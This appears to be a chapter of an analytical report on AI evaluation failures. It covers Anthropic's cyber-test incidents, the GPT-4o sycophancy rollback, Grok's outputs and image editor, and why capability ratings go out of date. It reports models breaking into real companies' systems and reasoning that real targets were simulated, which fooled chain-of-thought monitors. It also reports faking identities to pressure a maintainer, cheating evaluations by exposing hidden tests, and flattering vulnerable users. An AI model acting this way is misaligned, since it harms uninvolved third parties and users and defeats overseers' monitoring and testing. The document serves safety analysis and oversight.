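Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on a review the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. Staff checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. They found three incidents, the earliest from April, in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the review and had identified the three incidents by the next day.

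All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic with cyber evaluations. A model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, so these models, unlike OpenAI's agents, could reach it without having to escape from anything. Neither company knew about the connection, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between them.

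| Model | Runs | What the model did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then broke into a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

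Anthropic observed that a test range with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". That judgement is based on what the range contains, not on what the model could reach if the range were open. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, which protected Anthropic and its customers but not unrelated companies on the internet.

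In April 2026, Anthropic began a major effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At the end of August, it admitted that this work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but Irregular's tests relied mainly on the environment's configuration to keep models off the internet, and the environment was misconfigured.

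Either company could have caught the mistake by testing the internet connection before starting. Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The affected runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

### The fourth incident and a revised explanation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) disclosed a fourth incident. The July review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. In one run from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task, and nobody noticed for about seven months.

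Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that such serious break-ins were rare, though the mistake in July is a reason not to treat any search as complete. The Opus 4.7 incident also looked worse after the September report, which revealed that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

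Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models, in their written reasoning, treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

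The change is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and altered the evidence. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, becoming much less likely to continue the attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

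The internal research model had seemed the most reassuring case in July because it stopped the attack on its own. But it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck. Even a complete and accurate transcript of a single run can make a model look more dependable than it is.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents from the July report. Its live blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But its after-the-fact monitors, which use the chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. This result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's estimate too. OpenAI's monitor also examines actions, and the company's agents wrote openly about cheating, so the cheating may have been easier to detect.

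### Criticism from Congress and later reviews

Anthropic's early answers did not satisfy its critics in Congress. In a letter to the company's chief executive on 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had called its review "proactive". That is fair in that the victims it reached had not noticed the attacks, but OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

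Casar also complained that Anthropic had left most of his questions wholly or partly unanswered. He had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The answers matter because the fix for logs that nobody read is different from the fix for logs that are missing. He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents, and a week later the company disclosed a fourth.

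Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its experiments. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. On paper, METR has broader access than it and Redwood had at OpenAI, which limited the investigation to seven questions.

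METR has published other work on Anthropic that is separate from that investigation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's November study of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is also separate from its work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express.

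Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Kumari identifies the model as Muse Spark in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

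Kumari mainly discusses a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where developers share software. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the attack did not succeed.

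This case differs from Anthropic's other incidents because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In follow-up tests, Mythos 5 often continued even after AISI told it that the target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

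At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's experience shows why an initial scan is not conclusive, but METR's result suggests that break-ins are not inevitable when testing capable agents.

### Which explanations hold up

OpenAI acknowledges that the important warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents must see a lot of odd behaviour, and most of it probably leads to nothing. This is a reasonable defence of the team that saw something strange in late May, but a weaker one of the decision on 7 July, when responders had just found an administrator-level break-in on a server the agents used. Hindsight matters less in Anthropic's case, because the problem was a lack of checking rather than a misread warning.

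The agents got past OpenAI's barriers through a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI could not have repaired that flaw in advance, but it had good reason to expect others. Agents had already exploited the package server in May and June. The tests were also meant to measure how well models could attack software, and the barrier around the models was itself software, so OpenAI could rely on it less when a model did better on the tests.

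Anthropic's first explanation, an operational failure, accounts for the open internet connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. However, an internet connection does not force a model to attack anyone. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

The models' behaviour also mattered. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same setting and on the same task. Even 30% is far too high to make an open environment safe. Anthropic cautions that results from a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

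Both companies seem to have wrongly assumed that their test environments were safe, which helps to explain why the attacks went unnoticed for so long. OpenAI took about nine days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face to realise that its agents were involved, and Anthropic took between three and seven months to discover its earliest incidents. Neither company's incident report describes a formal decision to rate its test environment low-threat, but both companies treated it that way when they removed safeguards from capable models, told the models to hack, and watched them less closely than their everyday coding agents.

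OpenAI had network monitoring, so it had allowed for something going wrong. The monitoring detected the activity on 27 June, but staff let it continue once they knew it came from a test. Anthropic assumed that its tests were sealed, which seems to have made checking the connection look unnecessary. Since July, Anthropic has held that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system in which its models run.

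## Why can a minor update cause harm that testing missed?

A minor update can change how a model treats its users without giving it any dangerous new ability, so tests for such abilities may not reveal the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please.

### What changed in GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. Someone who was ill could have sent the same request.

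OpenAI had expected the April update to GPT-4o to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it. It was one of a series of updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small training adjustments separately and then combined them. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

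Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 7.2 and the honest one 6.8, so training starts to favour flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

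OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer when they read it, which may be well before they act on it and regret it.

### How the update passed its tests

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's maths, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it.

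The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI tested for cyberattacks and biological weapons only if a model might be at the frontier. It had released GPT-4.1 without a system card because of the same distinction. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

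The user trial could not make up for this gap. OpenAI had added a reward signal for users' approval to the model's training, and the trial measured much the same thing, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well on both.

Expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", came closest to finding the problem. Some said the updated model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it released the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

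The decision is understandable, because a vague feeling is a weak reason to hold back an update, and a company that acted on every such feeling would delay many harmless ones. OpenAI also reviewed general behaviour less formally than the risks it formally tracked, so the testers had no established way to use their unease as grounds for stopping the update. Still, a short delay to find out what was bothering them would have been a small setback compared with a public withdrawal.

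OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company acted quickly once it understood the problem, but it had already released the update to a service with 500 million weekly users.

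### The new release rules

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. Previously, it had used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a launch. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

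OpenAI concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Its new rules therefore apply to every release, whatever the company thinks of the model's capabilities. They still leave a lot to judgement, since OpenAI did not say how strong a negative impression has to be to outweigh good results.

### Why safety frameworks give little weight to such harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem. A risk must meet five criteria to become a tracked category: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools available before frontier AI), and "instantaneous or irremediable". Emotional dependence on a chatbot is plausible, and developers can measure it to some extent. But it usually develops gradually and is hard to connect to harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe.

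Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in an earlier beta version of the framework. OpenAI removed it on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the GPT-4o update, and did not keep it even as a subject for further research under the framework. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as ways to show where a piece of media came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on limits to political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

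In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) interviewed critics of the decision to give persuasion risk less weight. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people who know little about AI. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to make the change just as language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a "troubling trend" if companies downgraded risks as their systems came closer to posing them.

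An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and is less clearly harmful than helping with a weapons attack. Chatbots can also persuade people to question conspiracy theories, so a high score on a persuasion test would not necessarily be bad. These are good reasons to doubt that a capability threshold would work well for persuasion, but they don't make the harm less important. OpenAI's limits on campaigning also do little to protect someone whom the chatbot itself is influencing.

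The old category might not have caught the GPT-4o update either. A persuasion test normally measures whether a model can change someone's mind, whereas a sycophantic model confirms what the person already thinks. Steven Adler's complaint that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models is more relevant, because developers usually change a released model's personality by fine-tuning it.

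Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This suggests that a framework of this kind can cover manipulation. However, the threshold covers deliberate misuse that causes harm on a severe scale, so it would probably not apply to an accidental increase in flattery. In April 2026 the company added lower levels in some fields to help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

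The GPT-4o case is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Neither of OpenAI's accounts suggests that the update made the model better at designing weapons or attacking computers, so the company may have been right about the model's capabilities throughout. The case does show that several changes can look good separately and produce bad behaviour together. They could also produce a more dangerous tendency, such as concealing mistakes from a supervisor, but we can't judge how likely that is from a case of flattery.

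### Tests for mental health and emotional reliance

In October 2025, six months after the failed update, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced two additions to the company's standard tests for new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the mental-health test covers conversations in which a user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional-reliance test covers answers related to unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Many of the test conversations are very long and contain bad answers from earlier models, which makes it harder for the new model to respond well.

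OpenAI also ran the tests on the August version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 27.3% of that model's answers passed the mental-health test and 50.7% passed the emotional-reliance test. Yet OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Both claims can be true because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

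The GPT-5.1 card gives somewhat different scores for the August model, perhaps because OpenAI had revised the tests, as it had warned it might. The table uses the GPT-5.1 card's figures for all three models.

| Share of answers that passed | GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

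The large improvement in October should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to measure its progress. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers in difficult mental-health conversations. They agreed only 71–77% of the time about which answers were desirable, so even a careful test of this kind is inexact.

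GPT-5.1 Instant then did slightly worse than its predecessor on both tests. OpenAI released it anyway, disclosed the declines and promised to investigate. The release was defensible because the drop was small compared with the gain since August, but a capability rating would not detect this kind of change. OpenAI continued to treat the new models as High in biology and chemistry, and found no plausible chance that they would reach that level in cybersecurity or self-improvement.

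User trials can show that most people like an update, but they are too small to show much about how it affects the people it is most likely to hurt. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about 15 people in the first group and seven in the second. At the same rates, 500 million users would include 750,000 people in the first group and 350,000 in the second.

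### Grok's instructions and its image editor

A developer can also cause harm without retraining a model. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code around Grok, its chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, and accidentally brought back old instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

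xAI tested the instructions to find which ones were responsible. They told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to produce more of it. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* reports. If so, a test of the model without those instructions would have given the same result before and after the change. But the model was not blameless, since it followed instructions that it should have ignored when they led to praise for Hitler. Musk himself said it had been "too compliant".

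xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). By July it had good reason to test every change to Grok's instructions before release.

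The image editor did more serious harm. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with requests as simple as "remove her clothes", Newswav reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to SpaceDaily. The centre extrapolated these totals from a random sample of 20,000 images.

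X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. Five days later it announced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, and Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the measures also applied to paying users. The separate Grok app could reportedly still undress people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

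A framework like OpenAI's would probably not have required extra scrutiny of this feature, because a model can generate sexual images of real people, which can do lasting harm to each victim, without being any closer to a capability threshold.

British law comes closer to covering such changes. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. The duty applies to the service, so a company cannot avoid it by showing that the underlying model has not changed or is weak at biology. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had met this and other duties. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It was still publishing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom,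 2026), nine months after X restricted the feature. Most of the feature's known damage had occurred in less than two weeks.

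## How soon does a low rating go out of date?

A low rating can be wrong from the start because the tests missed something the model could already do. It can also become wrong later, as people improve the model, give it better tools or let it reach more systems. Better initial testing prevents only the first problem, so the developer has to examine the model again to catch later changes.

### Ratings that are wrong from the start

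One common cause is weak elicitation. If testers give a model poor tools or stop it too early, they will underestimate what it can do.

Stopping tests too early has become a bigger problem. Testers normally limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write on a task. These limits once made little difference, because older models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026, this changed for frontier models in cyber tests around November 2025. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

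AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to take it across a capability threshold. The institute found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by roughly the same amount. The increase in the example is between four and five doublings, so each one would add a little over five percentage points.

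An attacker could easily afford the larger budget. At the 50-million limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive run less than $60. Testers pay more because they have to run many tasks repeatedly. Running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 at the average price, which is a small expense for a new frontier model but adds up if a developer repeats the tests for every minor version.

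A small budget also hides the results that matter most. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, so low-budget tests are more likely to underestimate hacking ability than medical skill.

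Testers may also examine an earlier version of a model than the one people end up using. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI first tested. The newer checkpoint completed the 20-hour attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten. A rating based on the earlier checkpoint would not have reflected this improvement, even though the model's name was the same.

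A model's behaviour can change during training too. OpenAI searched one of the training runs behind the research model in the Hugging Face breach for unauthorised messages between agents. The overall rate of these messages stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Only counting incidents in an early version would have given little warning of how the finished model behaved.

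Other tests are too easy or too short to show the limits of a model's ability. The longest task in AISI's main set of cyber tests takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so the results give only a lower bound on its ability.

METR has a similar problem with its "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest, so the measurements were weakest for the most capable models.

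### Three estimates for one model

METR (2026) found even greater uncertainty when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case, it hid code in its draft answers to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts to cheat.

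| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, that difference amounts to about 18 months of progress.

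None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible. Discarding the attempts avoids this question, but it left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks. Finding a hole in the test is also evidence of a skill that matters to someone worried about hacking.

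METR considered none of the estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own data and would work poorly for a model that broke the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR reported that this did not change its conclusions.

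The problem extends beyond METR's tests. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

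### How a finished model becomes more capable

An accurate rating can become wrong because people can improve a finished model for far less than it costs to train a new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, and software that organises a model's work. It compares them by their "compute-equivalent gain", the multiple of the original training computation that would produce the same improvement. If giving a model a web browser improves it as much as training it with five times the computation would, the browser's gain is five.

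Most of the techniques examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some were worth more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step required no retraining and was worth more than a ninefold increase on many benchmarks, although it made each answer about ten times as expensive.

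A fivefold gain would exceed the fourfold increase that once made a model "notably more capable" under Anthropic's rules. The comparison is rough because these gains were often specific to one kind of task, while extra training tends to improve a model more generally. Davidson and colleagues also worked from other researchers' published results and had limited confidence in each estimate.

Davidson and colleagues' figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe models of GPT-3's generation. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so an ordinary test already includes much of the benefit of those techniques. But testers still can't try techniques that nobody has invented, so Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" below the level of danger, like the one Anthropic dropped in 2024.

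More recent measurements show large gains from giving models more computing power while they run. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%, according to AISI's July study. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. It rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to four hours for another recent model.

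A low-budget test can produce a rating that is wrong from the start or one that becomes wrong later, depending partly on the price of tokens. If users could already afford 50 million tokens when the developer tested the model with 2.5 million, the developer underestimated the model from the start. If the price fell later, the rating may have been reasonable at first and gone out of date without anyone changing the model.

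New tools can make a model more dangerous without making it more knowledgeable. Davidson and colleagues mention connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. A model that could previously only describe a procedure could then help carry it out. Fine-tuning can also strengthen one dangerous skill while leaving general test scores almost unchanged.

New permissions increase the damage a model can do with the abilities it already has. Suppose a developer gives a coding assistant a low rating because it can only suggest changes, which a programmer must approve. If the developer later lets the assistant apply its own changes, a mistake the programmer would have caught can now reach customers. Another test of the assistant's coding ability might not reveal this added risk, because the score could be the same as before.

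Wider access gives people more chances to find a method that works. If each attempt at a harmful task has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may fail repeatedly for the same reason. But users learn from each other, and a successful prompt can spread quickly.

### The same model in different settings

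A change of setting can affect how a model behaves as well as what it can do. In experiments after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that the software and instructions of its coding product, Codex, could cut out-of-bounds attacks in ExploitGym to less than 1% of the baseline rate. OpenAI measured that baseline with the simpler instructions it normally gives research models.

How often attacks still occur depends on the baseline. If a model attacked outside systems in half of its runs, a reduction to 1% of that rate would leave one attack in every 200 runs. OpenAI's experiments were preliminary, and it reported how far the rate "can" drop, so the usual reduction may be smaller. Even so, a reduction close to this size would justify a much lower rating for the model in the product than in the test.

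OpenAI had given agents different token allowances, some far larger than its customers can use, to measure their maximum ability. Agents that reasoned for longer could also be more likely to join the unsanctioned message board.

A small token budget can therefore make a model look less capable and better behaved than it would be in longer use. A developer that tests an agent on half-hour jobs has little evidence about how the agent will act after two days on a job it can't finish.

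A low rating for short coding tasks under Codex's instructions should therefore not apply to the same model in a research cluster without those protections. Bad behaviour in the cluster also doesn't prove that the coding assistant is equally dangerous.

### What can change in six months

Developers also review their models on a schedule, and six months is a common interval in Anthropic's policies. The doubling time of task length gives an estimate of how far the frontier might move in that time. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles one and a half times in six months and grows to about 2.8 times its starting value. If it doubles every 89 days, it doubles slightly more than twice and grows to about 4.1 times its starting value.

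| Time for task length to double | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |
| 40–50 days | 3.5–4.9 times | 13–24 times |

The seven-month figure is METR's estimate for the period since 2019, and the 89-day figure is its estimate for the period since 2024. The four-month figure comes from AISI, which analysed METR's data using tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of 50%. The analysis found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months with Mythos Preview included.

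The fastest rate comes from AISI's cyber tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that task length doubled every 67 to 91 days when AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens, but every 40 to 50 days when it allowed 50 million. Newer models make better use of a large token budget, so tests with a small one understate their progress. This trend covers only narrow cyber tasks and models released over about a year, so it is a poor basis for predicting the next six months.

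A six-month review interval may be short enough at one of the middle two rates but not at the other. Suppose a developer's best model can handle two-hour tasks, and the developer thinks a model that could handle eight-hour tasks would be dangerous. Task length has to double twice to reach that point. If it doubles every four months, that takes eight months, so a six-month review comes in time. If it doubles every 89 days, that takes 178 days, so the review comes a few days too late.

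Progress also comes in jumps. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* notes that METR's time-horizon estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is a 2.4-fold increase, whereas steady doubling every four months would have produced an increase of about 1.5-fold. A review finished just before such a release could be badly out of date within weeks. Outside measurements may not help immediately, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that new estimates can appear well after a release and that METR skips some models.

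Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show systems are much less capable than METR's trend implies. He found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of that trend predict.

The data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support a more mixed conclusion. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents were more successful on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months, even if dependable performance improved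 more slowly. Low success rates matter for safety because an attacker can try repeatedly, whereas a company replacing a worker needs reliable results.

AI progress may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At twice the pace, a developer that had reviewed its models every six months would need to review them every three months to allow the same change between reviews. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace implies an interval of between two and about four and a half months.

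This estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators also thought the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

### When to reopen a fixed model's rating

These growth rates describe a series of new models. A model whose weights stay the same does not become 2.8 times as capable in six months just because its successors do. Its rating is more likely to go out of date after an event such as gaining a new tool or permission than after a set number of months.

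Time matters more when a developer or regulator rates a whole class of models, such as "small models" or "models anyone can download". AISI found in July 2026 that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A judgement that downloadable models are too weak to be dangerous could therefore become wrong within months, even if the models it originally covered haven't changed.

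METR used event-based reasoning of this kind in November 2025, when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models. It found no risk-critical changes to the model's "affordances, architectures or training incentives", meaning what the model could use, how it was built and what its training rewarded. It also estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. Such a measurement can reveal an unexpected gain that a list of known changes could miss.

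Other changes deserve attention even if the model itself is the same:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a newer checkpoint | Abilities and behaviour that the extra training could affect |
| New tools or agent software | Dangerous tasks that the model previously failed |
| Larger token budgets or much lower prices | The hardest tasks, at a budget users can now afford |
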